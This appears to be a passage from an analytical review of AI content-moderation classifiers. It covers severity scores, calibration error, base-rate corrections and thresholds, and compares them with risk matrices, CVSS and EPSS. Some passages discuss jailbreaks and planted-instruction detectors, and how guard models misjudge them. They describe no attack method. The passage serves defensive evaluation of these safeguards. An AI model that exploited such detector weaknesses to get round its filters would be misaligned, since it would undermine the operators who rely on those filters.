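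Ding and colleagues also conclude that existing classifiers are brittle when the policy changes, partly because Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. But F1 usually falls when unsafe items become rarer. A filter that blocks 80% of unsafe items and 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 80 when half the items are unsafe, as under the strict policy, and 67 when a quarter are, as under the loose one. Much of Qwen3Guard's fall could therefore have happened without any change in how well it separates safe from unsafe items. FlexGuard with tuned thresholds fell only from 84.0 to 78.3, so it probably did adapt better than Qwen3Guard.

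FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench, because it learned from scores that Doubao assigned using the same team's definitions of the five tiers. If Doubao also proposed the FlexBench labels, as the matching agreement figures suggest, the benchmark partly measures how well FlexGuard reproduces Doubao's judgments. On other public benchmarks, which have their own safe/unsafe labels, most of FlexGuard's lead disappears. It averages 84.0 on prompts, against 84.4 for BingoGuard and 84.0 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. On responses it averages 88.3, against 87.2 and 87.6.

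### Finer scores and better labels

FlexGuard's output is finer-grained than a severity level, but the model was also trained on more detailed labels. Ding and colleagues trained several versions of it to see which parts of their method helped.

| What the model learned from | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| 0–100 scores generated from safe/unsafe labels | 64.6 | 58.5 |
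| 0–100 scores from a language model using the tier definitions | unclear | 75.3 |
| The same scores, rescaled to fit the safe/unsafe labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Full method, with reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

In the second version, each safe item got a random score that averaged 20, and each unsafe item got one that averaged 80. The model could output any number from 0 to 100, but it had learned nothing about severity beyond safe and unsafe. Compared with the first version, the average barely changed on prompts and fell by six points on responses. Replacing the random scores with ones based on the tier definitions raised the average on responses by almost 17 points. (The paper's average for that version on prompts must be a misprint, because it is lower than the worst of the three scores it averages.)

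Better labels therefore explain most of the improvement. The experiment does not include a classifier trained on the same detailed labels but limited to five output levels, which would show how much the finer output adds. The two results for the full method give a rough idea. With fixed thresholds at 20, 40 and 60, only the tier of a score matters, so a classifier that reported just the tier would make the same decisions. Tuning the thresholds uses the finer score and adds about 1.5 points on both prompts and responses, a useful gain but a small one compared with the effect of better labels.

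Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared versions of their own model on 11 tests. Going from two labels to five gave the largest improvement, and a continuous score added a little more.

Differences between FlexGuard scores within a tier also don't necessarily reflect differences in harm. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a response describing methods of torture scores 94. It gets 80 points for very detailed methods, 8 for how concentrated the violent content is, 3 for describing several methods and 3 because violence makes up at least half the response. Padding the same methods with harmless text could lower the score without making them less dangerous.

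### Moderation scores and clinical risk

A violation probability can stand in for severity only if it rises with severity. Yin and colleagues found that the probability guard models gave to "unsafe" correlated only weakly with the severity level of their expert-labelled responses. This finding is compatible with Qwen3Guard's respectable results on FlexBench, because half the items in FlexBench are benign. A classifier can do fairly well there by separating harmless from harmful content, even if it can't distinguish degrees of harm.

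Krishnan and colleagues removed most of that easy part of the task by using only posts from the suicide forum, 516 in all. One psychiatrist assigned each post to one of the four levels. OpenAI's moderation service returns continuous scores for several kinds of self-harm content. The team took the higher of the self-harm and self-harm intent scores and divided it at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to get four levels. They also tried a weighted combination of three scores with its own cut points.

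The typical score rose from each clinical level to the next, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlapped so heavily, especially for ideation and behaviour, that no fixed cut points separated them cleanly. The weighted version did slightly better than the simple one. Its macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for the four levels) was 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. Its most common error was labelling less severe posts as attempts.

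The same version scored 0.860 when it only had to separate the two upper levels from the two lower ones. Flagging every post would already score 0.787, because 65% of the posts belong to the upper levels. Cut points that work tolerably on one kind of text can also fail on another. On a second set of 405 short sentences written by a clinician, the moderation scores reached only 0.40 to 0.43 on the same task, while flagging everything would give 0.50.

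General-purpose language models did better at assigning the exact level when the team gave them clinical definitions. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 on the Reddit posts. But on the simpler task of separating the upper levels from the lower ones, it scored 0.836, slightly below the moderation scores. The better system therefore depends on whether an operator needs all four levels or a single cut-off.

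The comparison disadvantages OpenAI's service, which is designed to flag content that breaks a policy, not to assess clinical risk. The team set the cut points by hand after looking at the scores. A systematic search might find better ones, but it couldn't remove the overlap. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the definitions and the instructions for the language models, which gave those models an advantage.

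Unlike the levels in most content filters, each of the four clinical levels corresponds to a response: offering resources, planning for safety and follow-up, prompt evaluation, or emergency care. A threshold between levels has a clear meaning because someone has already judged which action suits each level, though that judgment applies only if the level is right.

### The SciHazard formula

SciHazard multiplies its hazard levels by the sum of two ratings of the answer, executability and net-new risk, rather than comparing the levels with a cut-off. The levels seem consistent. Three language models judge how strictly regulators control the substance or method involved, and whether the question's purpose is defensive, educational, possibly offensive or openly about building a weapon. A fixed table then converts the two judgments into a level. On 360 questions, the models' majority verdict matched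 the experts' level 91% of the time and was never more than one level away.

The levels' consistency doesn't justify multiplying them, though. The formula treats level 5 as five times as hazardous as level 1. Going from level 1 to level 2 doubles the score, while going from level 4 to level 5 raises it by only a quarter. If hazard grows exponentially, as perceived severity did in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, each step should multiply the score by a similar factor.

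Adding the two ratings of the answer is also questionable. SciHazard argues that harm requires both, since perfect instructions that anyone could find elsewhere add little danger, and new information that is too vague to use adds little either. But a sum lets a high rating on one make up for a low rating on the other. An answer rated 4 for executability and 1 for net-new risk totals 5, while one rated 2 on both totals 4. Taking the lower of the two ratings would fit the argument better, and it reverses the order, giving the first answer 1 and the second 2.

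*SciHazard* compares its automated scores with scores based on the experts' ratings, using quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Agreement was 0.774 for its own method and 0.407 for the best of four rival methods with the same underlying model, Gemini-3.1-Pro. But the paper calculates the experts' scores with the SciHazard formula, which favours the method that uses it. The comparison shows that the system can reproduce experts' ratings fairly well, but it doesn't show that the formula measures harm. The results for the separate ratings are more informative because they don't depend on the formula. Agreement with experts was 0.764 for executability and 0.722 for net-new risk, against 0.548 and 0.397 when the same model gave each rating directly.

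Another test supports the detailed ratings. The team changed critical values in harmful answers, such as temperatures, so that the procedures would no longer work. With Qwen3.5 as the judge, the average SciHazard score fell by 27%, while a simple rating of overall harm by the same model fell by less than 2%. Adding irrelevant pseudoscience raised the SciHazard score by about 1% and the simple rating by 17%. Checking whether instructions would work evidently makes a model's ratings less sensitive to text that only sounds dangerous.

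### Errors that count the same

Because F1 ignores severity, a filter with a higher F1 can let through more harm. Suppose two filters each wrongly block 100 safe items under FlexBench's loose policy, where 500 items are unsafe. Filter A misses 50 items, all extreme, and has an F1 of 86. Filter B misses 100 items, all high, and has an F1 of 80. If allowing an extreme item does 100 times as much harm as allowing a high one, Filter A lets through 50 times as much harm as Filter B. Filter A's six-point lead in F1 is twice FlexGuard's lead over GPT-5 on responses.

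Agreement measures have the same weakness. The share of exact matches counts all errors equally. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises larger errors more, but it measures an error's size by the number of levels between the two scores, so confusing safe with low receives the same penalty as confusing medium with high. Applying the expected-loss rule would require weights for how harmful each type of error is, which none of these benchmarks includes.

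The benchmarks also do not record what happened after someone read a response or a filter blocked it. Krishnan and colleagues, for example, had no data on what later happened to the people who wrote the posts. Their results measure agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of a single post, so a system could score higher without preventing any more deaths.

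## How well classifier probabilities are calibrated

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the right threshold for blocking is a violation probability of 10%. A classifier score of 0.1 corresponds to that threshold only if about a tenth of the messages with that score are violations. A classifier can have a high F1 or agree closely with human raters without meeting this condition, so researchers have to measure calibration separately.

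### Expected calibration error

A formula converts a guard model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a violation probability. If the "unsafe" score is 4 higher than the "safe" score, the formula gives 0.98, but that doesn't guarantee that 98% of the items assigned that probability are violations.

Liu and colleagues compute the expected calibration error from 15 equal bins of confidence. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions that fall into three of those bins.

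| Mean confidence in the answer | Predictions | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 200 | 75% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 85% | 300 | 75% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 99% | 500 | 91% | 8 points | 4 points |

The last column adds up to an error of 9%. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, and both kinds of gap add to the error. Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor.

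### Nine guard models in 2024

By that standard, all nine open guard models they tested were poorly calibrated. They used 12 datasets and evaluated only whether the models classified text as safe or unsafe, because the models and datasets divide harm into different categories. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, for MD-Judge. The highest were about 28% for both prompts and responses.

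A single model's error could also vary widely, as Llama Guard's did, from 9% on one set of prompts to 68% on another in which every prompt was harmful. Several models, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence and were wrong too often to justify it. Some of the nine models, including MD-Judge, did not have this fault.

Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The six models that can rate prompts had an average error of about 51% on them. WildGuard had the lowest error, but it was still 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8.

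More than 20 points of WildGuard's calibration error must come from correct answers given with too little confidence. Its F1 of 92.8 means that at most about 13% of its answers can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong answers. Lowering all of WildGuard's confidence scores would make the underconfidence worse.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. WildGuard's calibration error was 9% on responses from Qwen and 37% on those from Koala. But each group had only about 60 responses, and small samples tend to inflate the measured error.

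### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides both raw scores by a number T, the temperature, which someone chooses by fitting the probabilities to labelled examples:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s)/T))

If the logit for "unsafe" is 4 higher than the logit for "safe", a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.98 to 0.88. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items, so it doesn't help an operator who finds a threshold by experiment. It may help a lot when the operator calculates the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is.

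Liu and colleagues also tried two methods that need no labelled examples. Contextual calibration measures how the model rates an empty message and corrects for any bias towards one answer. Batch calibration estimates this bias from the model's average answer on a batch of real messages. The table shows the average error, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Guard model and task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
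|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Temperature scaling was the safest choice, but it usually helped only a little. The test was hard because the team fitted each temperature on 450 prompts from one dataset and used it on all the others. Fitting it on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better.

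Batch calibration fails when a batch contains mostly one kind of message. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so a model that always answers "unsafe" is right. Batch calibration adjusted for this pattern as if it were a bias, which raised Llama Guard 3's error on that dataset from 7.6% to 24.9%.

### Classifiers with better calibration

Most guard models estimate the probability of a one-word verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which instead hides some of the words in a message and estimates how likely those words are if the message is unsafe and how likely they are if it is safe. Its score is the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods, and a standard formula converts this score to a violation probability.

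LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 8.75% on seven datasets, the lowest of the 13 models compared, though its error reached 16% on one dataset. Llama Guard 3 was close at 9.5%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but its calibration error was 13.8%. The team also ran LLaDA-Guard as an ordinary one-word classifier but reported only its ranking and F1 results, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the new method.

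The team also found that some probabilities for responses depend partly on the prompt. When they paired the same safe response with an unsafe prompt instead of a safe one, Qwen3Guard's probability that the response was unsafe rose by 0.39 on average, and LLaDA-Guard's by 0.10. Liu and colleagues had seen the same effect with blank responses, which Llama Guard 3 rated 63% likely to be safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

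Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports a lower calibration error for ResponseGuard, a small model that rates a chatbot's response together with the prompt and any image in one step. The error was 4.3%, and rescaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%.

Although ResponseGuard was well calibrated, 17.2% of its verdicts were wrong. Good calibration does help identify doubtful cases. When the model abstained on the half of the items where its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

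Calibration errors from different papers are hard to compare. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, Lek and colleagues report an error of 28.8%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report 4.5% in *UniGuard*. One likely reason is that Lek and colleagues used strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe. ResponseGuard's 4.3% therefore doesn't prove that it is better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard.

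Calibration can also get much worse when the input has an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on records of AI agents using tools and on policies written by the user. Every public guard model had a calibration error above 30% on at least one of these tests. Their own model's average error was 18.5% with temperature scaling and 7.9% when they included calibration in its training. They couldn't measure the error of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because those models' interfaces don't return word probabilities.

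### Probabilities from repeated sampling

Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" let researchers check probabilities only for groups of items. ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is trained on an estimated probability for each item. It predicts from a chatbot's first few words whether the full response will be unsafe. To create a training target, the team had the chatbot continue from the same opening 16 times and had another model judge the results. If that model judges four of the 16 continuations unsafe, the target is 0.25.

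On one set of prompts, ProbGuard's calibration error was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best rival. This comparison favours ProbGuard because the team measured error against targets made the same way as its training targets, rather than against human labels. Most of the rivals were trained to classify text, not to predict how a chatbot would continue.

The targets are also too coarse to check a 1% threshold on a single item, because they move in steps of 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of continuing unsafely, all 16 continuations will be safe about 85% of the time, and the target will be zero. Using 16 continuations instead of 128 changed 3.6% of safe/unsafe decisions.

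Training on many similar openings could average out this sampling error, but it can't remove the judge's mistakes. In one test, the judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses. At that rate, an opening that always leads to a safe response would still have an average target of nearly 6%.

### Why reasoning classifiers are hard to threshold

Classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are often almost certain of that verdict. Na tested one such classifier, GuardReasoner-VL, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When Na limited it to flagging at most 1% of safe items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

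If 3% of harmless messages get the maximum score of 1, no threshold can limit false positives to 1% and still flag anything. A threshold of 1 or lower flags at least those 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, on one family of benchmarks, but a larger study from Apple found a similar pattern. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 to classify content with or without reasoning. Reasoning made it more accurate overall. With reasoning, it caught 77% of unsafe items at the usual threshold of 0.5, but also flagged 15% of safe ones. When false positives were limited to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without.

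The team then stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the violation probability. For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. On average, it also rose steadily for other harmless messages that the model ended up flagging.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number didn't catch more unsafe items than using its word probabilities. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 15.5% of unsafe items using stated confidence and 16.8% using word probabilities. With reasoning switched off, it caught 10.0% and 30.6%, respectively. The team suggests that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to allow a fine threshold.

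Reasoning can also help. In checking answers about Covid against source documents, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, again with false positives limited to 1%. Averaging the two scores caught 79.2%. This may be a practical remedy, although it requires running the classifier twice.

Temperature scaling can't help a detector that catches too few harmful items at a fixed false-positive rate, because it keeps the items in the same order and the detector would catch exactly the same ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) leaves open whether temperature scaling would help detectors of planted instructions, some of which rank items well overall but miss many attacks under strict false-positive limits.

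### The base-rate problem

Even if a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in both testing and real use, most of its flags can be correct in testing but wrong in real use.

| 10,000 messages | Harmful | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are harmful | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% are harmful | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

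Blocking may still be worthwhile when only 15% of flags are right. The filter in the second row makes 5.5 false blocks for each harmful message it stops. That trade is acceptable if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false block. But the workload can be large if people review the flags. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its analysts would have to review about 500 legitimate emails a day, about as many as the phishing emails the team receives.

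Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful items than that. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the share of harmful prompts is 13% in ToxicChat, 44% in WildGuardMix and 65% in Aegis.

A probability that is accurate on one of these sets therefore needs Elkan's correction before an operator uses it on real traffic. In terms of odds, the correction is:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds of a violation in the new traffic / odds of a violation in the old data)

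If a model is well calibrated on Aegis, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to about 0.35 in traffic where 1% of messages are violations. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities assume that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, so adjusting them for the same traffic means subtracting about 4.6 from the raw score.

Skipping the base-rate correction can drastically change what a blocking rule does. If a model is calibrated on data that is half harmful but used on traffic that is 1% harmful, an operator who wants to block messages with at least a 10% chance of being a violation needs a cut-off of about 0.92 on the model's original scale. A cut-off of 0.1 would block messages with a true violation probability as low as 0.11%, which implies that a miss is about 890 times as bad as a false block.

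The correction also magnifies small differences near certainty. For the same model and traffic, an original probability of 99% becomes 50%, while 99.9% becomes 91%. An overconfident classifier produces many scores in this range, where a slight error in the original score greatly changes the corrected probability.

Real traffic often breaks the formula's assumption that harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. At those thresholds, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of real users' prompts. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

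### From crude levels to probabilities

Severity levels discard information, so operators may do better to use probabilities, but only if those are accurate near the blocking threshold. A low average error doesn't guarantee this. With the earlier weights, the threshold for an item that is either safe or high severity is a violation probability of about 1%. If calibration error is measured with 15 equal bins, the top bin covers all confidence above 93.3%. Items with violation probabilities of 0.1% and 6% both fall into that bin, as confident "safe" predictions, even though they are on opposite sides of the threshold.

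Suppose this bin contains 1,000 messages scored 0.5%, of which 25 are violations, and 1,000 scored 4%, of which 20 are. The average score is 2.25%, which equals the share of violations, so the bin adds nothing to the calibration error. If every violation is of high severity, the operator should block both groups. A filter with a 1% threshold would block only the second group, although the first contains more violations.

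*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that Prompt-Guard-2, which detects planted instructions, had a calibration error of 6.2% on a mixture of harmless items and attacks, but 90.7% on the attacks alone. Selecting only the attacks makes even well-calibrated probabilities look wrong, so the second figure doesn't prove bad calibration. For example, if 5% of items are attacks and a detector gives every item a 5% chance of being one, its calibration error is zero overall and 95% on the attacks. This detector also can't tell attacks from harmless items, so a low calibration error isn't evidence that a filter catches attacks.

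Rare harms also leave too little data to check small probabilities. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 messages that a classifier scored 1% and finds ten violations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the operator couldn't tell whether these messages belong above or below a 1% threshold. If severe violations make up one message in 10,000, a random sample of a million messages would contain only about 100 of them. Labelling more messages near the threshold would help, but the operator would still need new labels whenever the traffic changed.

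Reporting levels instead of probabilities doesn't fix these faults, because a classifier that gets the probabilities wrong can also assign the wrong level. An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can still find a cut-off by experiment, as Elkan recommends, but only if violations occur often enough for the operator to count them.

A violation probability does not measure severity, even when it is perfectly calibrated. The calibration studies described here assessed only the probabilities of safe and unsafe, not the probability of each severity level.

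The probability of the highest level is the hardest to check and often matters most. Item A, the cryptic message from the earlier example, had a 3% chance of high severity, and blocking it was right. If the true chance were 0.3%, allowing it would be right, with an expected net loss of about −2. The two probabilities differ by only 2.7 percentage points, so a classifier could give 3% instead of 0.3% for every such message and still have a low calibration error.

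## Evidence from medicine, engineering and software security

Filter operators rarely learn what happens after a decision to block or allow. Some other fields have better records. Health agencies know how common many infections are, and security companies track which software flaws attackers exploit, so researchers can compare ordinal ratings with these data rather than only with other ratings.

### Infections in donated blood

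Vatanpour and colleagues looked for real hazards that might reproduce Cox's worse-than-chance ratings. They chose 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit and used estimates of how common each was in Canada from 1987 to 1996. These ranged from less than one in a million to 90% for the Epstein-Barr virus. The team judged severity by criteria from the UK's National Health Service and gave each of the five levels a number ten times the one before, from 10 to 100,000.

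The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix never rated a smaller risk (frequency multiplied by severity) above a larger one. It rated two very common viruses medium, and both had a higher risk than the ten infections it rated low. But the risks within the low category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 for bacterial contamination to 3 for the TT virus.

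Reversals appeared only after the team added four invented hazards, which they generated by fitting a curve to the 12 infections and filling a gap in the data. The matrix rated two of the four medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although the TT virus, which it rated low, had a higher risk than either. So the error can occur with realistic numbers, but four invented points can't show how often it does.

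A cut-off on severity alone would do worse on the same data. A cut-off at medium severity would select six infections with risks from 0.004 to 0.1 (HIV, syphilis, hepatitis B and C, and two others) but exclude Epstein-Barr, which has a risk of 90. However, these figures depend on the tenfold spacing between severity levels, and it seems implausible that Epstein-Barr in donated blood is 900 times as great a risk as HIV. If each level were 100 times as bad as the one below, HIV would be slightly riskier than Epstein-Barr.

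A low rating may also mean that precautions are working. If a manager dropped the precautions against HIV because its rating was low, the rating would soon be wrong.

Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions, whereas a content filter blocks or allows each message according to its rating. The worst cases may be rare in a filter's traffic, as they are in the blood data, but the filter's operator has to judge a stream of new messages instead of 12 well-studied infections, and has no table of how often each kind of message leads to harm.

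### Oil and gas

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed the oil and gas industry's use of risk matrices in a 2013 conference paper, which JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises. Their search of a petroleum engineering database returned 527 papers. They removed 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and dropped repeated examples, which left 30. The sample therefore shows how advocates of matrices use them, and other companies may use them better or worse.

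Five of the 30 papers used descending scores, where 1 is the most likely or most serious level, and the other 25 used ascending scores. This choice can reverse the ranking of two hazards when a company multiplies likelihood by severity. Suppose that, on ascending five-level scales, hazard X has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and hazard Y has likelihood 2 and severity 3. The products are 5 and 6, so Y ranks as the greater risk. With descending scores, the same hazards get 5 × 1 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. A lower product now means a higher risk, so X ranks as the greater risk.

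The reviewers also found that changing the width of the categories changed the ranking of risks, except for consequence categories with ascending scores, and that small shifts in the boundaries could greatly alter the priorities. A top category that starts at $20 million gives a loss of that size the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis that also reviewed 30 petroleum papers, concludes that such faults are inherent in matrices and recommends decision analysis instead. This goes further than the evidence, because these reviews examined worked examples, not the results of companies' decisions. Nobody therefore knows how much money the errors cost or how much they reduced safety. But Thomas and colleagues also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

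For a filter with a single severity level, the sensitivity to boundaries and the open-ended top category still matter, but the scoring direction does not.

### How people read severity levels

People who choose a cut-off need to understand how far apart the levels are. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants. The experiments used the matrix from the National Risk Register, the UK's official list of threats to the country. Each step up its five likelihood levels makes an event about five times as likely. For example, level 2 covers 0.2% to 1%, and level 3 covers 1% to 5%.

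In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells got larger towards the top right, or a short text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which risk had the greater impact. They also answered 18 questions that depended on understanding that the steps were unequal, such as which of two measures had reduced a risk's likelihood more.

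On those 18 questions, people with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people with the text averaged 7.2, which was not a significant difference. People who used the matrix with growing cells averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant advantage over the text.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the previous one, but some people saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The first group scored 7.6 on average and the second scored 10.4. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could read straight off the labels. That group still scored much higher when those questions were excluded. Moving the explanations from a separate legend onto the axes had no overall effect.

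The team also asked participants whether to spend money on reducing a risk's likelihood or its impact by one level. Participants slightly preferred to reduce impact, and the format did not affect this preference in the first experiment.

Even with the better labels, people answered fewer than 60% of the harder questions correctly. The participants were members of the public, so risk specialists might do better. The experiments are only indirectly relevant to filters, because the operator who chooses the cut-off, not the software that applies it, has to interpret the labels much as the participants did. Microsoft's labels of 0, 2, 4 and 6 could easily lead an operator to think that high severity is three times as bad as low. Labels that showed the real ratios would probably help, but someone would have to estimate those ratios first.

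### Patching by severity score

Software security offers the closest parallel to a content filter, because many organisations fix any flaw whose severity score exceeds a threshold. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. According to the *User Guide* for CVSS 3.1, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

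Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, a guide for security teams, quotes advice from FIRST, the association of security teams that manages CVSS, that basic scores "should not be used alone to assess risk". The guide adds that many organisations use them alone anyway. The basic score describes a flaw in general, but CVSS has optional adjustments for changes over time and for the system that contains the flaw.

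Scores can also change abruptly. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes a flaw that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had scored 9.1. The maintainer asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, which the CVSS calculator could also produce, and CISA updated the record within ninety minutes. A company that patches every flaw scored 7.0 or higher would have had to fix this one at the old score but not at the new one.

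Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he comes close to advising software vendors to skip CVSS and justify their own ratings of high, medium or low.

### Arithmetic on ordinal inputs

Version 3 of CVSS computes the base score from eight ratings, such as how an attacker can reach the system and how much the attack damages confidentiality. The ratings are categories, which CVSS converts to numbers. A flaw gets 0.85 for attacker access if it can be exploited remotely, 0.62 if the attacker needs access to the local network, 0.55 if they need access to the machine, and 0.2 if they must be physically present. An equation then combines the numbers, and one of its terms includes a 15th power.

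Critics object that the specification doesn't justify these numbers or the equation. Several CVSS maintainers co-wrote *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), which agrees that "such math is invalid in most cases". It explains that the CVSS maintainers first sorted real flaws into severity levels by judgement, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those levels. The mathematicians couldn't find one that fitted perfectly.

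Their defence is that security teams mostly want to know which flaws are worse than others. If the equation ranks flaws as experts would, a team can use it without knowing why it works. To test this, 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS made pairwise comparisons of 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers combined the comparisons by a voting procedure and looked for the set of scores closest to CVSS that agreed with the result. The CVSS scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one type of flaw had the wrong severity level, with a score of 6.8 (medium) instead of 7.2 (high).

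This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinions, at least for common flaws, but not that those opinions correspond to harm. NIST (2022), the US standards institute that published the study, acknowledges that no ground truth has been available for CVSS. Agreement between harm classifiers and human raters has the same limitation.

A ranking of software flaws shows which to fix first but not where to put the cut-off, and the same limit applies to content filters. A team that ranks flaws correctly by severity may still rank them wrongly by risk, because attackers are more likely to use some severe flaws than others.

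Version 4 of CVSS addresses much of the complaint about arithmetic. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers grouped about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and used the comparisons to rank them by severity. Experts then set the boundaries between severity levels. Scores now come from a lookup table (CERT/CC, *CVSS v4*). A harm classifier's developer could build a scale the same way, but the result would still be a ranking based on opinion.

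Another criticism of the scores misreads the specification's "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points. Mell and colleagues explain that this figure is only the largest gap between the score of any flaw that experts had rated and the score range for its level. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) took it as the error of any score. On that reading, a flaw scored 8.9 has a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical. The true error of a typical score could be smaller or larger than 0.5. Knowing it would help a team decide how to treat flaws just below a cut-off.

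### Severity and the probability of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw and ignores the flaw's severity. It uses machine learning on data such as published attack code and records of past attacks. Its developers compare patching rules by effort, coverage and efficiency. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects, coverage (recall) is the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and efficiency (precision) is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

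The most recent comparison by these measures is in *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which develops the model. It covers about 239,000 flaws and checks which ones attackers exploited in the following 30 days. Empirical Security published the figures for a CVSS cut-off of 9 separately, and they may come from slightly different data.

| Patching rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
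| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| CVSS 9 or higher | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |
| EPSS version 4, with a cut-off that gives similar coverage to CVSS 7 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

A company with all of these flaws would have to fix about 121,000 under the first rule and about 14,000 under the third to catch roughly the same number of exploited ones. Picking 50.7% of flaws at random would catch about 50.7% of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule still did about 1.5 times as well as chance. With a cut-off of 9, it did 2.8 times as well as chance. Part of this advantage may come from the CVSS score including how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a purely ordinal scale of consequences might do worse.

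Coverage counts every exploited flaw equally, which favours EPSS in this comparison. Each rule misses about a quarter of exploited flaws, but all those the CVSS rule misses score below 7, while EPSS could miss some of the most severe. Coverage, like F1, therefore doesn't measure how much harm gets through.

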